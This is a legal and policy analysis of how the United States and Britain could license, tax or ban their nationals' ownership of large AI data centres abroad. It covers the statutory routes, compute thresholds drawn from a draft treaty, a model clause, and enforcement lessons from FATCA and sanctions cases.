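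Congress could end the emergency, but Trump could veto the resolution. If every member voted, Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and around 30 Republican representatives to override the veto.

### Stretching the COINS Act or the export rules

The COINS Act gives the Treasury Department clear authority to ban outward investment, but Congress wrote the six countries of concern into the act, so the department can't add another country, such as Finland, by regulation. The department can identify further types of transaction, and an official might try to use that power to cover data centres in any country. This would probably fail, because the rest of the act concerns businesses linked to the listed countries.

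The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the act also preserves the president's other powers. This makes it harder for owners to argue that Congress, by listing six countries, ruled out an IEEPA order for any other country.

Export licensing is the stronger indirect route. The Commerce Department already requires licences for advanced chips going to about 45 countries, including five it added in November, according to The Legal 500. It could add Finland and then refuse licences when the recipient had an American parent. The AI Diffusion Rule was a partial precedent because it capped the computing that trusted American companies could have abroad. The 2018 export control statute also exempts licensing from the usual judicial review of agency decisions, so an owner would have few grounds besides constitutional ones for challenging a refusal.

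The statute has limits. Its main grounds for controls are national security and foreign policy, so a rule explicitly meant to keep construction jobs in Ohio would be open to challenge. It bars the government from charging for licence applications, so licence fees could not serve as a disguised tax. It also lets the department regulate Americans' activities only in listed fields, such as weapons and foreign military intelligence. Owning a commercial data centre is not on that list, so the department would have to regulate the chips rather than ownership of the data centre.

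### Why a new statute should state its reach

If Congress barred companies from owning more than 10,000 AI chips without a licence but did not mention chips abroad, courts would probably apply the law only to chips in the United States. They presume that Congress intends its laws to apply only within American territory unless it clearly indicates otherwise.

The presumption applies even when everybody involved is American. Ali Boureslan, an American citizen, worked in Saudi Arabia for an American oil company and sued it for discrimination. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the federal law against employment discrimination did not cover him there, because its general wording did not show clearly enough that Congress meant it to apply abroad. Congress amended the law the same year to cover Americans working abroad for American companies.

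*Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) extended this strict approach to securities fraud. Australians who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia sued in New York, alleging that the misleading figures came from the bank's mortgage business in Florida. Lower courts had been asking whether enough of the conduct or its effects were American. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that the statute covered only shares listed on American exchanges and other purchases made in the United States, so the alleged conduct in Florida was not enough.

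In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether the statute clearly indicates that it applies abroad. If it doesn't, the court identifies the statute's "focus" and applies the statute only if the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. Suppose the American firm's board in Texas approves the purchase of chips in B. A statute that doesn't clearly indicate it applies abroad would still apply if its focus is the decision to invest, but not if its focus is owning or running the machines.

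The European Community had sued the tobacco company RJR Nabisco over an alleged money-laundering scheme. The Supreme Court justices agreed that parts of the racketeering statute applied abroad, but held four to three that its separate clause on private lawsuits covered only injuries suffered in the United States. A law on foreign compute should therefore specify where each part applies, including the ban, the duty to report and the penalties. The safest wording identifies the people the law binds, "wherever located", and specifies that it covers data centres outside the United States.

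### New data centres and existing ones

Congress can regulate commerce with foreign nations, and a law that stopped Americans from starting new projects abroad would raise few constitutional problems, because nobody has a right to make a particular future investment. A law that forced Americans to give up data centres they already owned would lead to more litigation, mostly under the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process and requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property.

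Due process matters mainly when the government acts against an individual owner. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farm projects near a navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The owner of an existing data centre could expect at least the same treatment before the government issued an order addressed to it alone. If a statute set a general deadline for all owners, the government would not have to give each one a hearing.

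Congress may also make economic laws partly retroactive if it has a rational reason. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a tax amendment that reached back more than a year, but it distinguished that amendment from the wholly new taxes on past gifts that it had struck down in older cases. A data centre tax would also be new, so backdating it to Trump's announcement would carry some risk. Criminal law is stricter, so Congress can't make it a crime to have built a data centre in 2024, but it can punish an owner who keeps one after a future deadline.

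Compensation is the least settled question. If the government seized the American firm's shares for itself, it would have to pay for them. If it instead ordered the firm to sell them to somebody else, the firm would keep the proceeds, and courts would be much less likely to award compensation for a low sale price. Under the usual test, courts weigh the owner's loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested and the character of the government's action. If a hurried sale brought $700 million for a stake worth $1 billion, the firm would lose 30% of the stake's value, and the Supreme Court has upheld regulations that reduced a property's value by much more than that.

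Cases on national security also favour the government. In 1988 a federal appeals court refused compensation to Americans whose jobs in Libya had ended because of President Reagan's sanctions. In 2024 another appeals court rejected ByteDance's claim that the law forcing it to sell or close TikTok in the United States was a taking, partly because ByteDance could still sell. That reasoning would be weaker if the host state blocked every sale, or if the only permitted buyer offered almost nothing.

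An American owner keeps these rights abroad, but owning through foreign companies may complicate them. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the American constitution, so the operating company in B could not claim compensation for itself. The American firm would have to sue over its own shares. In 1984 a federal appeals court let an American sue after his ranch in Honduras, which he owned through other companies, became a military training camp. The Supreme Court later set that judgment aside, so it has little authority as precedent.

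A cautious statute would let owners keep existing sites for several years, or would compensate owners who could show an unavoidable loss. Exempting existing sites altogether would avoid most of the litigation, but the statute would then not apply to the largest American holdings abroad.

The table applies all this to the measures discussed so far, and adds a simple duty to report.

| Measure | New data centres | Data centres already owned |
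|---|---|---|
| Reporting to the Commerce Department | Lawful now, under a 1976 statute on investment surveys | Lawful now |
| IEEPA ban in a hostile country | Lawful now | Probably lawful now |
| IEEPA ban in every country | Doubtful | More doubtful, because it would disrupt settled investments |
| COINS Act ban | Lawful now, but only with a link to a listed country | No power to force the sale of a lawful holding |
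| Refusing chip export licences | Probably lawful now, for security or foreign policy reasons | Can stop upgrades, but can't force a sale |
| Tax | Needs Congress | Needs Congress, which should tax income and not ownership |
| General licensing law or ban | Needs Congress | Needs Congress, and may require compensation |

The 1976 statute already requires Americans who own 10% or more of a foreign business to answer regular surveys. The Commerce Department could add questions about chips and power capacity, but the law allows the answers to be used only for statistical and analytical purposes. Officials could learn how much compute Americans own abroad, but they could not use an owner's answers against that owner.

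### How Britain would do it

A British government would also need legislation for a tax, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids the Crown to raise money without Parliament's consent. But the prime minister normally leads the majority in the House of Commons, so the government could usually pass the act if its own members supported it.

British courts also presume that statutes don't apply abroad, but they can't strike down an act of Parliament that does. An owner forced to sell could invoke the right to property under the Human Rights Act 1998. If the act requiring the sale were clearly worded, a court could at most declare it incompatible with that right, which would leave it in force.

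Without a new act, British ministers face limits similar to the American president's. A 2018 sanctions law lets them restrict British citizens' and companies' dealings abroad, and they used it in 2022 to ban new investment in Russia. But its financial restrictions must concern particular people or those connected with a named country, so it is a poor basis for a ban that covers data centres in every country. The Treasury once had much broader control under the Exchange Control Act 1947, which required British residents to get permission to send capital abroad, even to friendly countries, until the government lifted the restrictions in 1979.

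## How a rule on foreign AI computing could be written

A bill about China already contains much of the wording that an ownership rule would need. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate as S. 321, would forbid Americans to hold shares in certain Chinese AI organisations or to lend to them. Part 850 regulates only deals, but S. 321 bans "holding or managing an interest". Americans who already own such shares would have one year after the bill became law to get rid of them.

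S. 321 would still make a poor rule on computing facilities. It has no size threshold. It covers only organisations that research AI or make goods incorporating that research, and only if they also have links to Chinese military strategy, surveillance or human rights abuses. A company that only rents out servers might therefore fall outside it. Anyone adapting the bill to data centres worldwide would have to choose which interests, facilities and countries to cover, and what to require of the owner.

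### Which interests count

S. 321 defines an interest to include one held "directly or indirectly through any chain of ownership". It also covers derivatives and other contracts that copy the financial return of ownership. Otherwise, the American firm in the example project could sell its shares to a foreign bank and keep earning the same return through a contract under which the bank passed on every dividend and gain.

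But the bill has no minimum stake and no exemption for listed shares. A teacher whose pension fund tracks a Chinese share index has a tiny indirect interest in many companies. Only the word "knowingly" would protect her, and she might lose that protection if she read the fund's annual report. The problem would be much bigger for data centres, because most American pension funds hold shares in Microsoft or Alphabet, which own many data centres abroad. A rule on compute therefore needs a minimum stake, such as 10%, and a separate test for owners who hold less but control the site.

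S. 321 bans "lending money or extending credit". That would cover ordinary bank loans, which Part 850 does not. It might also cover the sale of cooling pumps to a customer who has sixty days to pay. The bill is less clear about whether a bank could keep a loan it had made before the deadline, since the bank would no longer be lending. A compute rule should settle this explicitly. It should also give a bank that seizes shares after a default a fixed period, perhaps a year, to sell them.

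The ban in S. 321 does not mention guarantees, leases or contracts to buy computing. Suppose the American firm guarantees the operating company's debt to a Singapore bank. No American money leaves the country unless the operating company defaults, but the bank may have lent only because of the guarantee. A ten-year contract to buy computing can have the same effect, because the operating company can borrow against the promised payments.

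Customers are the hardest group to define, since so many businesses buy some foreign computing. Limiting the amount of computing makes more sense than covering only leases of more than a year, because a tenant with 30,000 of the example project's chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 96 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 7 million chip-hours on H100s, whether the tenant uses 10,000 chips for 29 days or 30,000 for ten. Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour, so a customer could use its invoices to check whether it is over the limit.

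### Which data centres count

A drafter can define a large data centre by its installed capacity or by the size of the training runs it performs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses both. It contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban groups of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

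To convert one measure into the other, a drafter needs to know how fast the chips work in practice. At 40% of its top speed, as assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The calculation for a 10^26 FLOP run on the example project is then:

1. 50,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^19 operations a second.
2. 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 million seconds.
3. 5 million seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 58 days.

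| Training run | Where the number appears | Time on the example project | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring in the draft treaty | 8 minutes | 4 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in the draft treaty | 14 hours | 320 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Ban in Part 850, pause in the Sanders and Casar bill | 5.8 days | 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | What some commenters wanted for Part 850 | 58 days | 32,000 |

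These times depend heavily on the assumptions. H100s can perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% use, which would let the example project finish the 10^26 run in 23 days. A statute therefore has to specify how to count operations. The draft treaty counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. TPP avoids the problem because it multiplies speed by the length of the numbers.

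Capacity is much easier for an investor to check. The American bank can read the operating company's purchase orders before it lends, but it can't check a training run that a future tenant has not yet planned. But a capacity threshold also covers data centres that never train anything.

The two measures work well together if capacity determines who must report and training FLOP determine what is forbidden. The draft treaty's limits fit this pattern. By its drafters' calculations, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, so someone who stayed below the chip limit could hardly break the training limit by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few hobbyists would spend, and the example project has 3,125 times as many.

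Owners could try to avoid either limit by splitting up their chips or their training. The treaty counts chips together if they are in one place, work together over a network or have links faster than 25 gigabits a second between machines. Developers could train a model at home up to the legal limit and then continue training it in B. The treaty partly deals with this by setting a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models that existed before it took effect. A national rule would need to add up all of a model's training, wherever it happened.

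### Why any fixed number ages

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls about threefold every year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, an equally dangerous one would take about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. The example project could train it in two days instead of 58, using less than 4% of the computing allowed by a 10^26 limit. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computing 7.2-fold on its own.

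Some thresholds become outdated faster than others. The U.S. Senate text of Sanders's moratorium bill sets one at 20 megawatts, enough for about 14,000 H100s at the example project's rate of power use. As chips improve, 20 megawatts will power more computing, so the limit loosens even if training methods stay the same. A limit on the number of chips loosens in the same way. A TPP limit accounts for faster chips but not for better training methods. Ordinary commercial data centres also keep growing, so any fixed capacity limit will cover more sites that nobody meant to regulate.

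A regulator therefore needs the power to change the thresholds. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it. A national regulator could have a similar emergency power over training runs. It would need to change ownership limits more slowly, because a company that has built a 9,000-chip site under a 10,000-chip limit can't shrink it in a month.

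Lawmakers could define the danger directly instead of using numbers. Sanders and Casar's permanent ban does this. According to their summary, it covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition would not become outdated, but an investor could hardly apply it. Accounts of it already differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the system must exceed human ability, which would make one that only equalled it legal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits the bill would ban.

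Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate capabilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. The owner of a data centre is even less able to predict them, which is a good reason to base the rule on an imperfect number instead.

### Which countries the rule covers

A list of named countries is the simplest option for investors, but an American firm could avoid the rule by building in a neighboring country that isn't on the list. A worldwide rule would prevent this, though the American owner of a site in Britain would then need American permission even if British safety rules were stricter.

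The compromise is to cover every country except those with equivalent rules. Host states would then have a reason to regulate, since their American investors could avoid a second set of paperwork. The moratorium bill's export ban has a similar test, exempting countries with laws "comparable" to those the bill calls for Congress to pass. Those laws would require a safety review of AI products before release, but also union jobs, local consent, no subsidies and no increase in consumers' electricity bills. A country with the world's strictest limits on AI training might therefore fail the test because it subsidised data centres.

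The bill also doesn't define "comparable" or require anyone to publish a list of countries that qualify. An ownership rule would work better if one official compared only the laws that matter for its purpose, such as training limits and inspections, and published the results. The official would also have to check enforcement, because otherwise B could copy the American limits and ignore them. Owners would need a transition period when a country came off the list, because moving a data centre is harder than cancelling a shipment.

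### What the owner must do

The same definitions could support a ban or something much milder. The table applies six instruments to the American firm in the example project.

| Instrument | What the firm must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Sell its stake, or never buy it | The firm loses any influence over how the site uses its chips |
| Licence | Apply, and accept conditions | Officials need time and expertise to judge each project |
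| Notice | Report the chips, the owners and perhaps the main customers | The project goes ahead whatever the report reveals |
| Tax | Pay | A rich company can pay and train whatever it likes |
| Required share at home | Keep enough of its computing in the United States | The foreign chips can do anything |
| Home safety rules | Prevent uses of the site that would be illegal in the United States | The firm may lack the power to prevent them |

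ITIF, an American think tank that promotes technology, opposes the Sanders and Casar bill partly because China would not stop developing advanced AI if the United States did. Scher and colleagues also see a danger in acting alone, and estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They conclude that a ban must be international, while ITIF wants no ban at all. The objection to acting alone applies mainly to limits on AI development at home, because a ban on foreign ownership by itself would still let American companies train AI in the United States.

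A tax would suit a government that wants revenue or more construction at home. At the 2025 price, the example project's chips would cost about $1.6 billion, so a 20% purchase tax would be roughly $310 million. Congress would have to decide whether the American firm owed all of it or only 33%, about $103 million. Either way, a company that expected a training run to earn it billions would probably pay the tax.

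A required home share, like the 50% ratio in the AI Diffusion Rule, can also produce accidental violations. Suppose the American firm has 50,000 identical chips at home and 50,000 abroad. If it retires 10,000 old chips in Texas, its foreign share rises to 56%, although it has added nothing abroad. If a state moratorium then stops it from installing replacements, it can obey only by switching off or selling foreign chips. A drafter could reduce this problem by averaging the share over several years.

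Applying home safety rules abroad fits best with a federal limit on training, because such a rule targets the forbidden training run and leaves other uses alone. Chips that answer questions can be switched to training, but the draft treaty points to a partial solution. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions does. A licence could allow a site with slow connections to serve customers, and an engineer could check the cables before it opened. The regulator would still need regular reports, because the owner might install faster cables later or developers might find ways to train over slow connections.

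For safety, the most sensible approach is probably to require a licence and make following the home state's safety rules a condition of it. A government that doesn't yet know what its citizens own could reasonably start with a notice requirement.

### What the existing texts have on nationals abroad

S. 321 has the clearest wording on nationals abroad. Its definition of a U.S. person includes certain people "wherever located or employed", and any company that a U.S. person controls. The bill would therefore bind foreign subsidiaries directly, as the sanctions on Cuba do.

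The drafting is careless, though. The phrase "wherever located or employed" applies to a person who is a "protected individual" (an immigration-law category that includes citizens) "and" a foreigner with permanent residence. No citizen is also a foreigner, so read literally, the phrase does not apply to citizens. Citizens still count as U.S. persons under an older definition that the bill borrows, and a court would probably read the "and" as part of a list, but an American investor in Singapore could dispute whether the rule covers them. The U.S. Senate text also bans interests in a "Chinese entity of concern" and cites another part of the bill for the definition, but that part defines only "entity of concern".

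The bill summary by Sanders and Casar mentions neither nationals nor facilities abroad. Under its ban, "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligence. Because courts presume that statutes do not apply abroad, that wording alone would probably not cover a training run in B. The bill would also punish attempts to "circumvent" its prohibitions, and prosecutors might use that provision against an American company that made plans in the United States to move a forbidden run abroad. But an owner who only rents out chips is arguably neither developing nor deploying AI.

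The maximum penalties are 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. If that means dissolution, American authorities could dissolve the American firm but not the operating company, which exists under B's law.

The draft treaty's articles on training, chips and research don't mention nationals either. Each state must prevent forbidden training by "any entity within its jurisdiction". That could mean everyone on its territory, or everyone for whom it may make law, including its nationals abroad. The first article somewhat supports the wider meaning because it refers to development within states' "borders and jurisdictions", and "jurisdictions" would add nothing if it meant only territory. Scher and colleagues also describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. They want each state to be responsible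 for preventing its part of the work.

This uncertainty would matter if B refused to join the treaty. Member states would normally refuse to sell B new chips, but the American firm could argue that nothing stopped it from using the 50,000 already there. The drafters could remove the doubt by copying the nationality wording in Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention and extending it to companies.

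### A model clause

The following clause combines a licence with the home state's safety rules. Its facility threshold is 10,000 H100s because a site of that size can complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about a month. Scher and colleagues also think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres that large.

> 1. Citizens of this state, wherever they are, and companies formed under its law must not take or keep a covered interest in a large computing facility abroad without a licence, or let a company they control do so.
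> 2. A facility is large if its AI chips have more total processing performance than 10,000 H100s. Chips that work together over a network count as one facility.
> 3. A covered interest is (a) control of the facility, or at least 10% of its profits, held directly or through other companies; (b) a loan or guarantee for more than a quarter of the cost of its buildings or of its chips; or (c) a right to use more than 7 million H100-hours of its computing, or the equivalent, in a year.
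> 4. Licence holders must do everything in their power to stop anyone from using the facility for training that would be illegal in this state.
> 5. Nobody needs a licence for a facility in a state that the regulator has listed as having equivalent rules.
> 6. Anyone who has a covered interest when this law takes effect has two years to obtain a licence or give up the interest.

As a shareholder, the American firm needs a licence because it is entitled to 33% of the profits and because it controls the facility through the holding company. To avoid needing one, it would have to cut its stake in the holding company to below about 17% and give up control. With a 49% stake, it would still receive 29.4% of the profits. A saver who owns 1% of the American firm's shares has an indirect interest of 0.33% and needs no licence.

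The American bank needs a licence under paragraph 3(b) because it lends 70% of the cost of the building. If the building costs $600 million and the chips $1.6 billion, the bank's $420 million loan is only 19% of the total, so a clause that applied to loans for a quarter of the whole project would not have covered it. To comply with paragraph 4, the bank could make a forbidden training run a default under the loan agreement.

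If the customer is an American AI company that rents 30,000 of the chips all year, it has about 263 million chip-hours, more than 37 times the threshold, and needs a licence. It is the best placed of the three to obey paragraph 4 because it decides what those chips compute. An American shop that uses a chatbot hosted at the site is far below the threshold. A French AI company renting the same 30,000 chips would not need a licence, but its lease might include the American training limit, because the American firm has to do what it can to prevent a forbidden run.

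If B adopted equivalent limits and the regulator listed it, none of the three Americans would need a licence, and B would be responsible for stopping any forbidden run.

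## Finding and punishing violations abroad

To enforce an ownership rule, a home state has to find both the facility and its owners, and most sources of information are much better for finding one than the other. An American regulator could find the example project on a satellite image, because a site with 50,000 AI chips has large halls, cooling equipment and its own substation, and gives off a lot of heat. But the image would not show that an American firm owns 55% of a holding company in state C.

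### Finding the site and finding the owner

Scher and colleagues rate methods governments could use to locate AI chips. They consider satellite images very useful for sites with at least 10,000 H100s but only somewhat useful for sites with 1,000. Governments can also find large sites by their electricity supply, because high-voltage lines are visible from space and burying them takes long enough for the work to show up in satellite images. Sales records from chip and server makers help with much smaller sites, but smugglers don't appear in them. Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China illegally.

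| Source | Does it reveal the facility? | Does it identify the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power lines | Yes, if it is large | No |
| Chip sales records | Often, from the delivery address | Only the first buyer, who may resell |
| The owner's own report | Yes | Yes, if it is honest |
| Company ownership registers | No | Partly, above a minimum stake |
| Lenders' records | Yes | Usually, because lenders check who controls the borrower |
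| Foreign banks' reports on customers | No | Yes, for the accounts they hold |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, sometimes including secret agreements |

Registers of company owners are of limited use. Britain's register lists people who hold more than 25% of a company, so it would miss many of the 10% stakes that the model clause covers. The United States has retreated from building its own. Paul, Weiss includes the rules on beneficial ownership (who ultimately owns a company) among the measures that the government delayed or revoked in 2025. In March 2025, the Treasury Department exempted American companies and let foreign companies leave out their American owners, the people a compute regulator would want to find.

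The tax service may already know about the example project, because American companies must report on their tax returns the foreign corporations they control. But the form has no question about chips, and tax returns are confidential. GAO's *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019) found that Congress would have to change the law before the Treasury Department's financial-crime office could make full use of the tax service's data on foreign assets. A compute regulator would probably need a similar change in the law.

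Investigators can also start from a single transaction and work up the chain of owners. In April 2021 the Treasury Department's sanctions office learned of a pending transfer of shares in an American company. It traced the shares to Heritage Trust, a Delaware entity with more than $1 billion in assets, and from there to Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian under American sanctions. He had hidden his interest behind relatives, advisers and a series of companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *OFAC Hits Venture Capital Firm With Maximum Penalty For Russia Sanctions Violations* (2025). The office froze the trust's assets in June 2022.

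The firm managing the shares, GVA Capital, took more than two years to comply fully with a subpoena. It was registered in the Cayman Islands but had its headquarters in San Francisco, so the US government could still punish it. In 2025 the government fined GVA $216 million. A subpoena would have been much less useful if GVA's managers and money had all been abroad.

### How FATCA makes foreign banks report Americans

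Taxation offers the best-tested model for finding what citizens own abroad. Americans must report their foreign bank accounts to the Treasury Department if the accounts together exceed $10,000 at any point in the year. This system depended on honesty, because foreign banks did not routinely tell the American government about their customers. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which required a second report from taxpayers, on foreign financial assets above thresholds that start at $50,000. It also pressed foreign banks to report:

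1. The bank registers with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax service.
2. It looks for accounts that belong to Americans, including accounts in the name of a foreign company with substantial American owners.
3. Each year it reports the customers' names, taxpayer numbers and balances.
4. The IRS compares the bank's reports with the customers' own.
5. If the bank refuses to take part, American payers withhold 30% of certain payments to it, such as interest and dividends.

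A bank that receives $100 million of American interest and dividends would lose $30 million to withholding, which could be more than its profit on the investments. *The Offshore World According to FATCA* (Johannesen, Reck and colleagues, 2023) lists the bank's options: stop investing in the United States, stop serving Americans, report them or accept the loss. About 45,000 institutions in 190 countries reported 4.5 million accounts for 2018. Between 2014 and 2022, payers withheld more than $4 billion from institutions that stayed out, according to *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026), an audit by TIGTA, the official watchdog for the IRS.

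Bank secrecy laws in many countries prohibited such reports, so the United States negotiated agreements with more than 110 governments. Under most of these agreements, a bank reports to its own country's tax authority, which passes the information to the IRS.

More than 100 countries now exchange similar information under the Common Reporting Standard. The standard is based on tax residence, whereas FATCA also covers US citizens who live abroad. A Singapore bank's report on a British citizen living in France would go to France, not Britain. Britain could therefore use the standard to look for owners who live in Britain, but would need another source for British citizens abroad.

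### Evidence that owners responded

Hidden accounts are hard to study directly, so *Transparency and Tax Evasion* (De Simone, Lester and Markle, 2020) examines "round-tripping", in which Americans move money to a tax haven and invest it back in American securities as if they were foreigners. The paper compares investment in American shares from tax havens with investment from other countries, before and after FATCA took effect. Investment from the havens fell by an average of $7.8 billion to $15.3 billion, depending on the estimate. The higher figure is a 21% fall, according to *Good News and Bad News on Tax Evasion* (Andrews, 2019).

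This method works only if real foreigners who invest through havens had no reason of their own to pull out at the same time. The comparison with other countries rules out some other explanations, such as a general loss of interest in American shares, but not a change that affected only havens. The fall is also small compared with the nearly $2 trillion that Johannesen and colleagues found in Americans' haven accounts in 2018, although much of that money may have been properly declared.

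Some owners apparently moved money into assets that FATCA doesn't cover. After 2012, house prices rose about 4.2% more in countries that let foreigners buy freely than in countries that restricted them, and the volume of art in Geneva's tax-free warehouse grew faster than art imports elsewhere in Switzerland. Wealthy buyers from other countries could have contributed to both changes, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on shares.

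The clearest results come from an earlier crackdown, which began in 2008 and combined legal action against banks, agreements with tax havens and temporary offers of leniency. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) used individual tax records and found that the crackdown led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion, which raised tax revenue by between $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion a year. Most of these people began reporting their accounts without joining a disclosure programme or admitting past violations. Owners of unlicensed data centres might also come forward if they thought the government was about to find them.

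### What the IRS did with the reports

The IRS has collected far more information than it has used. By 2020 it had spent $574 million on FATCA and assessed about $14 million as a result, according to TIGTA's *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance* (2022). More than 330,000 Americans with foreign accounts above $50,000 appeared not to have filed the required form between 2016 and 2019, though errors in the data could account for some of them. The low assessments do not prove that FATCA failed, because people who start declaring income for fear of being caught pay tax without any assessment. The IRS could not tell the auditors how much extra tax it had collected this way.

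The 2026 audit covered the largest cases. The IRS had identified 405 people who seemed not to have reported very large foreign accounts, and it examined 12 of them. Five owed another $39.7 million in tax and $80,000 in penalties in total. The IRS sent another 241 people letters, most of which required no answer, and 34 of those people filed corrected returns that added nearly $1.4 million in tax. By then the programme had cost $683 million. TIGTA recommended that the IRS measure FATCA's effect on compliance and penalise people who failed to file, but the IRS rejected both.

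Some of the data are wrong. The 405 people supposedly had $6.2 trillion abroad, more than the $4 trillion that Johannesen and colleagues estimated for all Americans' foreign accounts in 2018. Three people accounted for nearly $6 trillion, and the auditors excluded them from their averages. Banks had also often omitted taxpayer numbers or supplied invalid ones, so the IRS could not match those reports to tax returns. Even after carefully cleaning the data, the economists could not confidently link almost 40% of the assets to an owner. Partnerships and similar entities held more than 30%, but the economists could trace most of those using the tax forms that American partnerships issue to their partners.

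### The cost to Americans abroad

FATCA targeted rich tax evaders, but it also burdened ordinary expatriates. Foreign banks closed Americans' accounts or refused to open new ones because a small account earned too little to justify the paperwork and the risk of a mistake. One person told GAO that banks in his country would accept an American who had more than $500,000. Others reported that foreign employers avoided hiring or promoting Americans who would have signing authority over company accounts, because the Americans might have to report those accounts to the IRS. FATCA also contributed to some people's decisions to give up their citizenship.

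GAO spoke to only a few dozen people and organisations and cautioned against generalising from them. A Democrats Abroad survey, reported in Republicans Overseas' *What is FATCA?*, gives some idea of scale. In it, 5% of respondents had been unable to open a savings or retirement account and 6% had been refused a position. About 40% of the savings accounts that banks closed had held less than $10,000. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The FACT Coalition, which supports the law, describes the closures in its *Fact Sheet Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act FATCA* as a problem of the law's early years.

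A compute rule with a threshold of 10,000 H100s would affect almost none of these people, since it would cover large data centres and not expatriates' savings accounts. It could still make Americans less attractive as investors or finance directors. The operating company in B might turn away an American who wanted a 12% stake if accepting her meant filing reports in Washington.

### Penalties that work from home

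A home state can punish an owner without sending police abroad, as the fines on Blackmer's American property showed. The size of the fine matters. Failing to file the FATCA form costs at most $60,000, which the example project would earn in 36 minutes at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. By contrast, people who deliberately hide a foreign account from the older reporting system can lose half the account's highest balance, according to Mondaq's *IRS Quietly Terminates Long-Standing Offshore Compliance Program*. The outbound investment rule caps fines for large deals at twice the deal's value, so the Treasury Department could fine the American firm up to $1.2 billion if it had paid $600 million for its stake.

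The case of Kollmorgen, an American maker of electric motors, shows how a state can find and punish violations that happen entirely abroad. In 2013 Kollmorgen bought Elsim, a Turkish company with customers in Iran, and told it to stop serving them. Elsim's managers kept sending engineers to Iran and had them record the trips as holidays. An Elsim employee reported this to Kollmorgen's ethics hotline, and Kollmorgen told the Treasury Department. In 2019 Kollmorgen paid $13,381 under the rule that makes American owners liable for their foreign subsidiaries' dealings with Iran. The penalty was small because Kollmorgen had tried to prevent the violations and had reported them itself. The Treasury Department also barred Americans from doing business with the Turkish manager it held responsible. It needed no help from the Turkish police, but it might never have learned of the trips if the employee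 hadn't reported them.

Individuals risk arrest when they come home. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer living in Singapore, gave a talk on cryptocurrency in North Korea in April 2019 after the State Department refused him permission to go. The FBI arrested him at Los Angeles airport that November, and in 2022 a court sentenced him to more than five years in prison. An owner who never returns is safer, because states normally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both countries, and owning a data centre would presumably be legal in B.

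Forced sale works in a similar way. An American court can't transfer the chips in B to a new owner, but it can order the American firm to sell its shares in the holding company and fine the firm every day until it does. The firm's directors could go to prison for contempt if they refused.

Losing future business may threaten a large company more than any fine. The U.S. government can exclude a company from federal contracts, and in 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. The government can also refuse licences for the next generation of chips. Foreign banks are vulnerable because they need to move dollars through New York. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for handling dollar payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A bank in B that feared a similar penalty would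 probably refuse to finance an American who lacked a licence.

### Applying the tax model to data centres

A compute regulator would have a much easier job than the IRS in one respect, because it would have far fewer cases to check. Only about 140 of the foreign projects that Richardson and colleagues reviewed had American operators. There are more now, but still few enough for officials to check each one by hand, whereas the IRS has to sort through millions of accounts. The big cloud companies would also mostly report their sites correctly, because they employ thousands of people who could expose a false report.

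Private owners behind several layers of companies are harder to identify. The regulator could copy FATCA and get the information from businesses that already deal with the data centre. Chip makers and lenders would have to ask each large data centre for the names of everyone who owns at least 10% of it, and a data centre that refused would get no more American chips. That threat would replace FATCA's 30% withholding on American payments, though data centres buy chips less often than banks receive those payments.

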